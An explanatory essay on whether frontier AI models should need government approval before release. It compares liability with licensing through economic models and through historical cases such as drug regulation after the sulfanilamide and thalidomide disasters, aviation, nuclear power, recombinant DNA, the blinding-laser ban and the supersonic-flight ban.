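# Technologies that needed government approval before use, and the lessons for frontier AI

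## What approval before release is, and when it is preferred to liability

Approval before release means that nobody may sell or use a product until a public authority permits it. Governments apply such rules to prescription drugs, airliners, nuclear reactors and some embryo treatments. Most other products go on sale without anyone's permission, and the courts can hold the maker liable if the product hurts someone.

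*Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for approving AI models in the United States, defines approval more tightly. A firm cannot legally market a product, and in some cases cannot even develop it, until the regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Lawyers and economists call such a rule *ex ante*, because it applies before any harm, and call liability *ex post*, because it applies after. Ex ante control has had supporters in AI for some years. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, cites a framework from the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would license advanced AI models, and *Certified Safe* lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had publicly backed approval.

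### From liability to a ban

Approval is one of six common ways to control a risky product. The lightest is liability after harm. A ladder maker, for example, can sell without permission but must compensate a buyer injured by a defective rung. Disclosure adds a duty to inform buyers, like the ingredients list on a packet of biscuits, but leaves the choice to them. Under notification, the maker tells the authority before release and may go ahead unless the authority objects in time, which is how American law treats new ingredients in dietary supplements. Self-certification goes further by requiring the maker to check the product against a published standard and declare that it complies, as most toy makers do before they put the CE mark on a toy for sale in Europe. A license is the approval itself, usually with conditions, as for a prescription drug. A ban forbids a use outright, as many countries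 do with lead paint in homes.

The ranking is rough, since a dog license costs its holder far less than a large damages award costs a manufacturer. The categories also overlap. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a new drug, so the law was closer to a notification requirement than to a modern license.

Licenses also cover different things. An aviation authority approves a type of aircraft, and the maker can then build many copies of the design. A driving license belongs to a person, a reactor license to a site, and a fireworks permit may cover a single evening. AI could need several kinds of license at once. Smith uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, while OpenAI would hold another to develop a model there and apply for a third before offering the finished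 model to customers. If only the last step needed a license, a rival state could still steal a model from a badly secured data center during training.

The burden of proof is a separate choice. A drug company that applies for a license must show that its drug is safe enough, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Under notification, a product with inconclusive evidence can be sold unless the authority finds grounds to object before the deadline. Liability puts the burden on the victim, who must show that the product caused the injury and often also that the maker was careless. For a technology that nobody knows how to test well, who bears the burden can matter more than the wording of the safety standard. In early 2024, Smith described the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy. If tests can't show whether a model is safe enough, licensing prevents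 the developer from releasing it, whereas notification and liability allow the release and leave the public exposed to the risk.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for highly capable general models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do.

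Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training starts, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest treating a very large amount as a first sign that a model may need regulating.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, it publishes the model's numerical parameters so that anyone can copy, run and alter the model. Nobody can recall those copies, so what happens before release is unusually important.

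Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. A rule that covers only sales does not apply to internal deployment, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main obstacles to a working approval system.

### How liability is supposed to work

The economist Steven Shavell distinguishes two basic liability rules in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard, called due care. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

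Suppose a firm spends *x* on precautions. The probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm picks the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

*x + p(x)h*

A firm under strict liability faces that total, because it pays *h* whenever an accident happens. It therefore chooses the right amount of care without instructions from an official. Negligence produces the same amount of care if the court sets the standard correctly, but a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of the activity. Shavell mentions research and development as conduct that courts would struggle to include in a standard of care.

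This argument for leaving a risk to liability works well for ladders, but it depends on conditions that do not always hold. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

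### Knowledge, lawsuits and running costs

Liability has the advantage when firms understand their own risks better than officials do, because it lets the firms decide how much care to take. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones. The regulator has to set one standard for all of them, so the safer firms spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little.

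Most AI expertise is in companies and universities, so this condition seems to favor liability. But developers do not know their own products well either. Smith notes that even the leading ones discover new capabilities and safety problems after release. Requiring tests before release can therefore produce knowledge that neither developers nor regulators had, rather than just moving the decision to regulators who know less.

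*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. It argues that risk assessment before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that policy should focus more on responsibility and compensation after harm has occurred. This is a strong reason to keep liability but a weaker reason to rely on it alone, because a firm that could not foresee a harm could not have taken it into account when deciding how careful to be.

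Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the injurer might never be sued. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, or the harm may be spread across so many people that no one person has reason to go to court. Shavell had health and environmental risks in mind, but open weights raise the same problem. If a stranger downloads a model, alters it and uses it for fraud, the victim may never learn which model was used. Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages. If only one injurer in four has to pay, damages of four times the harm restore the right incentive, provided the injurer has that much money.

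Liability can cost less to run than approval because a court examines only the firms that have caused harm, while an approval authority examines every applicant. Shavell (2012) shows in a stylized model that negligence saves on enforcement costs in this way. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The saving from examining only harmful cases is also smaller when there are few products to examine, and *Certified Safe* makes this point about frontier models, which only a handful of firms can afford to train.

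### When the firm cannot pay

The remaining condition is the injurer's ability to pay, and the argument about catastrophes depends mostly on it. Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it could not pay in full for the harm it might do.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and precautions costing $500 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the precautions would leave society $500 million better off. But the firm can lose no more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will take the risk rather than spend $500 million on precautions.

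Shavell writes the firm's problem as minimizing

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *y* is the firm's assets and *q* is the probability that someone sues. In the example *q* is 1. If the chance of a lawsuit were only one in two, the firm's exposure would drop to $50 million. Liability still does some work here, since the firm would pay for a precaution that cost $40 million and removed the risk. But it would not pay $500 million until it had at least $50 billion to lose. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, is worth far more than that, so for a developer of its size the argument needs a bigger disaster than this one.

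A tax or compulsory insurance could also remedy this problem. A tax equal to the expected harm would charge this firm $1 billion if it took no precautions. The firm could pay that, but it would rather spend $500 million on precautions. Compulsory insurance would work similarly if the insurer could observe the precautions and set the premium accordingly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual they would own. Trout works for an AI insurance company. Either remedy requires somebody to estimate the probability of harm, which is 1% in this example. That is the hard part for frontier AI, and a regulator deciding how much safety to demand would have to do it too.

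Trout also gives reasons why developers who could pay damages may still take too little care under liability. Safety research benefits rivals who did not fund it, competition for market share draws spending away from safety, and a young industry attracts overconfident founders.

### Using both

Governments often use both approval and liability. An American drug company has to test a new drug and obtain a license from the FDA, and it still faces strict product liability if the drug injures patients. Economists had generally treated the two as substitutes. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) set out to explain why using both makes sense.

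They explain this by firms' uncertainty about how much care a court will later require. A firm with only a vague idea of the standard tends to spend too little on care, because a little more barely improves its odds in court. If it knows the standard to within a narrow band, a little more care makes it almost safe from a verdict, so it tends to spend too much. An earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as one of little uncertainty. Frontier AI today looks much more like genetic engineering did then than like car accidents.

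When a firm is unsure how much care a court will demand, a regulatory minimum can give it a reason to take more care even if it already spends more than the minimum, because the minimum rules out the lowest standards the court might apply. Suppose a firm thinks a court could demand anything from nothing to $1 billion of precautions, with every figure equally likely. If it spends $500 million, it has a 50% chance of being held liable after an accident. If a regulator then requires at least $300 million, the firm expects the court to demand between $300 million and $1 billion, and the same $500 million leaves it with a 71% chance of being held liable. It would have to spend $650 million to bring that back to 50%.

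It follows that the regulator should set the minimum below the level of care it wants and rely on the threat of lawsuits for the rest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the proof needed one mild extra assumption, which they supplied. Two limits of the argument matter more for AI. If firms are already too careful, a minimum adds to the waste. The approach also works only if a firm that has met the regulator's standard can still lose in court, so it would fail if a license came with immunity from lawsuits.

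The lower minimum also assumes that the firm can pay. Kolstad and colleagues left bankruptcy out of their model. Shavell included it and found that using regulation and liability together is generally best, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. The exception is when the firm's assets or the chance of a lawsuit are very small. Liability then leads no firm to take more precautions than required, and the regulator should set the standard as if liability did not exist. The $10 billion firm is in that position. Its expected loss from a lawsuit is at most $100 million, so a regulator who wants $500 million of precautions has to require all of them.

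## Checking whether the rule came before or after the technology

People who doubt that governments can control a new technology often say that law always lags behind it. This is usually called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. If law is always late, a rule against releasing frontier models without permission may do little good.

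The phrase covers three different claims: that law always comes after people start using a technology, that lawmakers act only after serious harm, and that a law goes out of date after it passes. Each needs its own check, because a government could pass a law before anyone sells the product and still find the law useless ten years later.

### Who makes each claim

Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, says that rules always follow innovation and that a rule for something nobody has yet invented would be "an oxymoron". Margan says regulators wait until they understand a technology because they want rules they will not have to change. They also wait because they don't want to spend years on a product that fails.

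The claim about harm comes mainly from the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a society can easily redirect a technology while it is new but does not yet know what damage it will do. By the time the damage is clear, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

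The Collingridge dilemma does not quite imply that law must wait for a disaster. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes several ways to keep a technology controllable. One is to keep more than one technical option open. Another is to build many small units instead of a few very large ones, so that a mistake is easier to undo.

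Marchant's main concern in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) is that law becomes outdated. He argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down, so obsolete rules govern some problems and no meaningful oversight covers others. The writer Larry Downes had described this mismatch in 2009, writing that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

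Downes mostly welcomed the gap, as does Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who favors light regulation. Writing in The Bridge (2018), Thierer attributes the gap to cheap computing, a public that quickly comes to expect new products, and a government too bogged down to adapt. He suggests that "pacing benefit" might be a better name than "pacing problem". He would keep oversight but rely more on "soft law", such as industry standards and agency guidance. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer also criticizes scholars who call for early control without saying what it should be. That complaint is fair, and the best reply is to look at early controls that governments have adopted.

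### Why law and technology are not in a race

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objects to the idea that law lags behind technology. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she points out that most inventions require little or no change to the law. Killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder, and drivers of the latest car model must still obey the rules of the road.

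Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, adds that the metaphor treats law and technology as two objects, each at some measurable stage of progress. It is more useful to ask what has gone wrong, and Bennett Moses finds four common problems:

- A new activity may need a special law, perhaps to restrict it or to encourage it.
- Nobody may be sure how an existing rule applies. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was more like using the telephone or the post.
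- A rule may cover too much or too little. American disability law protected people with an impairment, but arguably not people whose genetic tests showed that they might develop one.
- A rule may lose its purpose. Some American states let cattle roam by making farmers fence them out, and then barbed wire made it cheap to fence off huge areas.

Requiring approval before release is one possible answer to the need for a special law. If the requirement arrives late, the product has still had to comply with ordinary law in the meantime, including the liability rules that Shavell analyzed. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes much further, arguing that the general rules of the common law, which judges develop case by case, are the best tools for governing new technology. On this view, special statutes written in fear protect established firms and suppress experiments. Bennett Moses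 is more cautious, arguing that courts adapt the law constantly, but slowly and piecemeal, and that some technologies need legislation.

### Four dates for each technology

Dates can settle much of this argument. For each technology, the record needs the year of the first working demonstration, the first commercial use, the first serious harm and the first binding approval rule. Comparing these years shows whether lawmakers acted before the technology was in commercial use and whether they acted before it caused serious harm. Finding out whether the rule became outdated requires tracing its later history.

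The dates depend on two definitions and one choice of starting point. "Serious harm" means deaths or grave injuries that people traced to the technology. A rule is "binding" if a national law required permission or a public funder made compliance a condition of its money. Medicines are far older than any drug agency, so the table starts with the sulfa drugs, the early antibacterials involved in the 1937 disaster.

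| Technology | First working demonstration | First commercial use | First recognized serious harm | First binding approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfa drugs (US rule) | 1932 | 1935 | 1937 | 1938 |
| Thalidomide (US rule) | 1954 | 1957, in West Germany | 1961 | 1938, tightened in 1962 |
| Aircraft (US) | 1903 | 1914, first scheduled airline | 1908 | 1926 |
| Civil nuclear power (US) | 1942, first reactor | 1957 | 1945, if the bombs count | 1946 state monopoly, 1954 licensing |
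| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1972 | 1982, first drug | None known | 1976, for publicly funded research |
| In vitro fertilization (UK) | 1978 | 1980 | None comparable | 1990 |
| Frontier AI models (US) | 2020, GPT-3 | 2020 | Disputed | No general approval law by April 2026 |

Frontier AI is already in use, so any rule requiring approval would come after the technology. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that by April 2026 California and New York had passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, but publishing a policy is not the same as asking permission. The federal government's actions on AI models in 2026 also came years after the first sales. The date of the first serious harm is disputed, partly because lawsuits over suicides depend on whether a chatbot's replies caused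 the death.

### Drugs: approval after two disasters

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee did so with sulfanilamide, a drug that patients had already taken safely as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. In June, a company salesman reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. Harold Watkins, the chief chemist, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments.

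Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* counts 105 deaths, and the FDA counts 107. The agency put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize them only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The FDA would have had no legal ground if the label had said "solution".

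President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. From then on, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Lawmakers seem to have waited for harm, but the case does not fit the Collingridge dilemma very well, because the knowledge was available early. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison, and that medical journals had already reported it was toxic.

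Congress also knew that the old law was weak, and before 1937 politics had been a much bigger obstacle to replacing it than ignorance. A replacement bill had been stuck for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. The agency had even exhibited dangerous or worthless products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded a woman. The deaths got the bill moving and prompted Congress to add the section on new drugs.

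The 1938 Act still let a drug go on sale if the FDA missed its 60-day deadline for objecting. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries were giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had recently joined the FDA, kept finding the safety evidence incomplete, and each time the firm had to resubmit, which restarted the 60 days.

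Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. The FDA estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with deformities in the 46 countries that had approved it. But firms could give American doctors unapproved drugs to try on their patients, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States.

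Newspaper reports in July 1962 about Kelsey's part in the thalidomide story revived a stalled bill from Senator Estes Kefauver. Congress passed it unanimously that October, without its original price controls. Drugs now needed the FDA's explicit approval, and the FDA could demand well-controlled clinical studies showing that they worked. Congress thus used the scandal to regulate effectiveness as well, which had not been the problem with thalidomide.

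Thalidomide is evidence for both sides. Congress tightened the law after the disaster, but the approval rule that kept the drug off the American market was already 22 years old when the application arrived. A general rule that comes too late for the product that provoked it still covers the products that follow. An approval rule for frontier models would likewise come years after GPT-3 but before any model not yet trained.

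### Aircraft: approval after two decades of flying

Orville Wright made the first powered flight in December 1903. In 1908 a plane Wright was piloting crashed in Virginia and killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in a powered airplane. The first scheduled airline opened in Florida in 1914, and the Post Office started flying mail in 1918. After the First World War the army sold its surplus planes cheaply, and traveling stunt pilots used them to sell rides at country fairs, usually without a license or an inspection.

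The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots and certify that aircraft were fit to fly. That was 23 years after the first flight, 18 years after the first death and 12 years after the first airline.

Much of the pressure for the Act came from the aviation industry, whose leaders thought that flying would never become a large business until the public believed it was safe. Aircraft had long been in use when lawmakers acted, and the lawmakers were influenced by accidents that had accumulated over many years rather than by a single disaster like the sulfanilamide deaths.

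Some law on flying existed before the 1926 Act. Connecticut began registering aircraft and licensing pilots in 1911, and Britain introduced certificates of airworthiness in 1919. Courts had considered flight much earlier. Under an old rule, whoever owned land also owned the air above it, up to the heavens. Bennett Moses cites an English case from 1815 in which the court worried that this rule would make a balloonist liable for trespass over every field on the route. The 1926 Act dealt with the problem by recognizing a public right to fly through navigable airspace.

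Regulating aviation late did not prevent effective control. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, counts civil aviation among the great successes of risk management, with fatal accidents in decline for decades. He gives several reasons: aircraft designs are highly standardized, competent organizations operate the aircraft, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone objects in principle to strict safety rules. On the strongest reading of Collingridge, the growth of the airlines should have made this kind of control almost impossible.

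### Nuclear power: a state monopoly before the first plant

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, as part of the project to build an atomic bomb. Four years later, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of the country's fissionable material and of the plants that made it, under a new Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also covered commercial uses that did not yet exist. Before licensing a commercial use, the commission had to report to the president on the use's likely social, political, economic and international effects.

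No reactor produced usable electricity until 1951, when an experimental one in Idaho lit some light bulbs. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, allowed private companies to own reactors with a license. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957. That was 11 years after the first act created a government monopoly and three years after the second introduced private licensing.

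So the law did not follow commercial use. It is harder to say whether it followed harm. Congress passed the 1946 Act a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mainly with weapons and secrecy in mind. If bombs and power plants are one technology, the rule came after enormous harm. If they are separate, it came 33 years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which Parson calls the only large-scale failure of a commercial reactor in the United States. That accident exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero.

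Shippingport is also a weaker example of licensing than the dates suggest. The commission owned the reactor and a local utility operated the plant, so the plant did not need a license. The test of the 1954 licensing system came with privately owned plants such as Dresden in Illinois, which opened in 1960.

### Recombinant DNA: researchers stop their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. It could lead to new medicines, but some of the scientists involved feared that altered microbes might escape and cause cancer in people. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how leading researchers suspended their own experiments and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a worldwide pause on certain kinds of experiment until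 researchers understood the hazards better. University and industry laboratories observed the pause, although some critics thought it sensational.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that the work could continue with restrictions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. These prohibited the most worrying experiments and required stricter containment for riskier work. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin produced by bacteria, reached the market after the FDA approved it in 1982.

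The recombinant DNA guidelines came before commercial use and before any known serious harm, so they are the clearest counterexample in the table. But they bound only institutions that took NIH money. Companies could ignore them, though most said they would comply. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

The insulin itself was a drug, so the requirements of 1938 and 1962 applied to it without a new approval law, as Bennett Moses would expect.

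We also cannot be sure that the precautions prevented anything. Parson points out that the experts had no reliable way to estimate the danger. They may have managed it well or taken a gamble and been lucky.

### What made early rules possible

Regulators had unusual advantages in both cases where the rule came early. The state owned nuclear technology. In genetics, a public agency paid for much of the research, and the scientists themselves warned of the risks. Both fields were also small enough for the government to know who was doing what. Parson argues that this kind of control can make up for poor knowledge of the risks.

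Governments do not need to own a technology to act early, since the NIH did not own the laboratories it funded. California began to require permits for testing driverless cars in 2014, four years before Waymo launched a paid service in Arizona. Governments also acted on blinding lasers, civil supersonic flight over land and, in Britain, mitochondrial donation before any of them was in routine use. These cases weaken the idea that governments can act early only when they hold a wartime monopoly.

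Having few actors to regulate helps, but it does not guarantee an early rule. Britain had only a few fertility clinics in the early 1980s, but Parliament did not pass its licensing law until 1990, 12 years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born.

Warnings from scientists are not enough either. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR arrived, researchers called for a pause on altering embryos that would grow into people. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies anyway. His work violated Chinese rules, and he later went to prison. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it.

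In the early cases, the authority seems to have controlled something the developer had to have, such as uranium, a research grant or access to public roads. Vermeer makes the related point that governments can control physical assets much more easily than knowledge or software. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption products for two decades, but the foreign users who most wanted encryption got it anyway.

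Frontier AI has some of these advantages. The few firms that train frontier models need large numbers of specialized chips. But private investors pay for most of the work, so a government cannot set the terms through its grants as the NIH did. Parson also lists artificial intelligence, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, among fields that are hard to regulate because one name covers many activities with different risks. A rule that applies only to frontier models would avoid some of that difficulty, if lawmakers can define which models those are.

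### Whether the cases prove too much

The even split between two late rules and two early ones comes from the choice of cases, so it doesn't show that governments act early half the time. Vermeer's cases (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) are not a random sample either. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and because they differed from one another.

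One good counterexample refutes the claim that law *always* follows use, however someone found it. The claim that law *usually* follows use is much harder to test, because two kinds of missing case bias the answer in opposite directions.

Technologies that never came under an approval rule are easy to leave out. The American government funded the early internet but deliberately left most design decisions to others, and nobody needed a license to launch a website. If cases like this are counted as ones where the law never arrived, the law looks slower to respond to new technology.

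Technologies that governments or companies held back are easier to forget than disasters. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas collects dozens of them, from nuclear-powered aircraft to weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. In one example, people in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Many of the projects ended because of cost or infighting, but counting those that ended because of a rule or a treaty would make regulation look faster.

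A fair count would begin with a list drawn up without looking at the dates. The list might include every technology that needs a federal license today and every one that Congress considered licensing but did not. The country would also have to be chosen in advance, because countries adopted rules at different times. Britain, for example, introduced national airworthiness certificates seven years before the United States did.

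### Why written rules still go out of date

The claim that law goes out of date holds up much better. Congress established the nuclear monopoly early, in 1946, but gave it up eight years later, before any commercial plant had opened. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 as researchers became less worried about the hazards. Among the late rules, the 1938 drug law needed major amendments after 24 years.

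Some laws become outdated much faster. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to ensure that copyright owners were paid for digital copying, which then meant copying onto digital tape. Winter and Bullock say that the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Most copying moved to computers and then to the internet, and Bennett Moses notes that the Act did not provide the intended compensation there.

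Licensing systems can also stay in place after the reasons for them have weakened. The United States began to allocate radio frequencies in 1927 because signals on the same frequency interfered with each other. Engineers have had ways to share a frequency since the 1940s, and Bennett Moses argues that the main case for exclusive licenses is now weaker. Kaminski (2023) offers a general explanation for such failures in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*. Lawmakers write a rule with a typical situation in mind, and when people start using technology differently, the rule can stop serving its goals even though its words have not changed.

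Broad wording can keep a statute useful as technology changes. The phrase "new drug" covered insulin from bacteria, which no one in Congress could have had in mind in 1938, whereas a law about digital tape was useful only while people used that format. This doesn't mean governments should wait to legislate, since rules they adopted late also went out of date.

Broad wording has limits, though. Bennett Moses argues that no drafting technique can make a statute work well for technologies its drafters could not foresee, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep the system current. Fairfield is more optimistic, arguing in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up and is often far ahead. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts, gather information and acquire flexible powers now, but to put off detailed rules for AI. They reason that regulators predict technology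 badly but need years to build the ability to respond. Dickinson prefers the common law, which would also avoid rules tied to one machine, but a court usually hears a case only after someone has been hurt, so this approach would not have protected the first children who took the elixir.

An agency can update only what the statute leaves to its judgment. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars the FDA from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later learned that many chemicals cause cancer in laboratory animals at very high doses, often with little relevance to the amounts people eat. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996 but left the clause in place for additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on the clause to revoke its approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency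 said does not occur in humans.

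## Choosing between a ban and a license

A licensing requirement keeps a product off the market, as a ban would, until an applicant can meet the standard. But undoing a ban usually takes a new law, treaty or regulation, whereas a licensing authority can approve the product as soon as the evidence improves.

Governments seem to choose bans for two main reasons. Sometimes they object to the product's purpose, so proof that it works safely would not change their minds. At other times they might eventually accept the product but cannot yet say what evidence would be enough.

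### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. The same light can damage the retina in a fraction of a second, and binoculars worsen the injury by concentrating the beam. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) traces American work on laser weapons to the mid-1970s, when the military hired two companies to develop them for attack helicopters.

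In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal, but the proposal failed. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, then held four meetings of experts on lasers, eye injuries and the law of war. At one meeting, the experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

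Governments became interested when blinding lasers were almost on sale. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M16 rifle and could blind people up to a kilometer away. Human Rights Watch warned that such weapons could soon reach guerrillas and terrorists, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense. The Defense Department had opposed a treaty, but on September 1 it announced that it would support one.

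The Army had signed a $16.8 million production contract the day before for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers and 25 training units, the first part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The department canceled the program five weeks later, while diplomats in Vienna were finishing the text of the ban. They adopted it on October 13, 1995, as a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons, and it took effect in July 1998. According to an ICRC statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its use on the battlefield.

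The drafters defined the banned lasers by purpose rather than by power or wavelength, because rangefinders can also blind people and every modern army wanted to keep them. The American delegation proposed to ban lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted a laser built to damage both a tank's sights and its crew's eyes. At the ICRC's urging, the final text covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

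A ban based on a weapon's purpose leaves room for argument about what that purpose is. The protocol does not cover incidental blindness from legitimate uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment. But Doswald-Beck points out that a laser aimed at binoculars does nothing to the binoculars and blinds the person holding them. Peters describes an Army legal memo written weeks after the vote. Under its reading, the treaty banned only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Secretary of Defense William Perry rejected that reading the next year.

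The protocol bans the use and transfer of these weapons but not their production. Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

Demand for blinding lasers was real but limited. The United States had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 without fully fielding any. Soldiers had other ways to stop an enemy, and the US Marine Corps worried that its own troops would risk being blinded whenever they looked at an enemy through binoculars. A country with a modern army had a lot to lose if cheap blinding lasers spread. The question could reopen if armies find they need powerful lasers against cameras, such as those on drones, and stop taking care to avoid blinding people nearby.

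### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight* that the American government flew supersonic military jets over St. Louis and Oklahoma City in the 1960s to see how residents would react. Many residents complained. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States from April 27, 1973, almost three years before the British and French airliner Concorde entered service.

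The FAA was concerned about sonic booms, but it banned flying faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, because that was easy to measure. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. The agency allowed permits for test flights, partly so that manufacturers could one day show that an aircraft could fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. ELR's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) noted that the policy put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly supersonically, not on the public.

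It is hard to say how much demand the ban suppressed. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect. Ordinary jets were a cheap substitute, and the ban still allowed Concorde to cross the Atlantic at full speed. But no airline was likely to order an aircraft to fly between New York and Los Angeles if it could not legally reach its design speed on the route.

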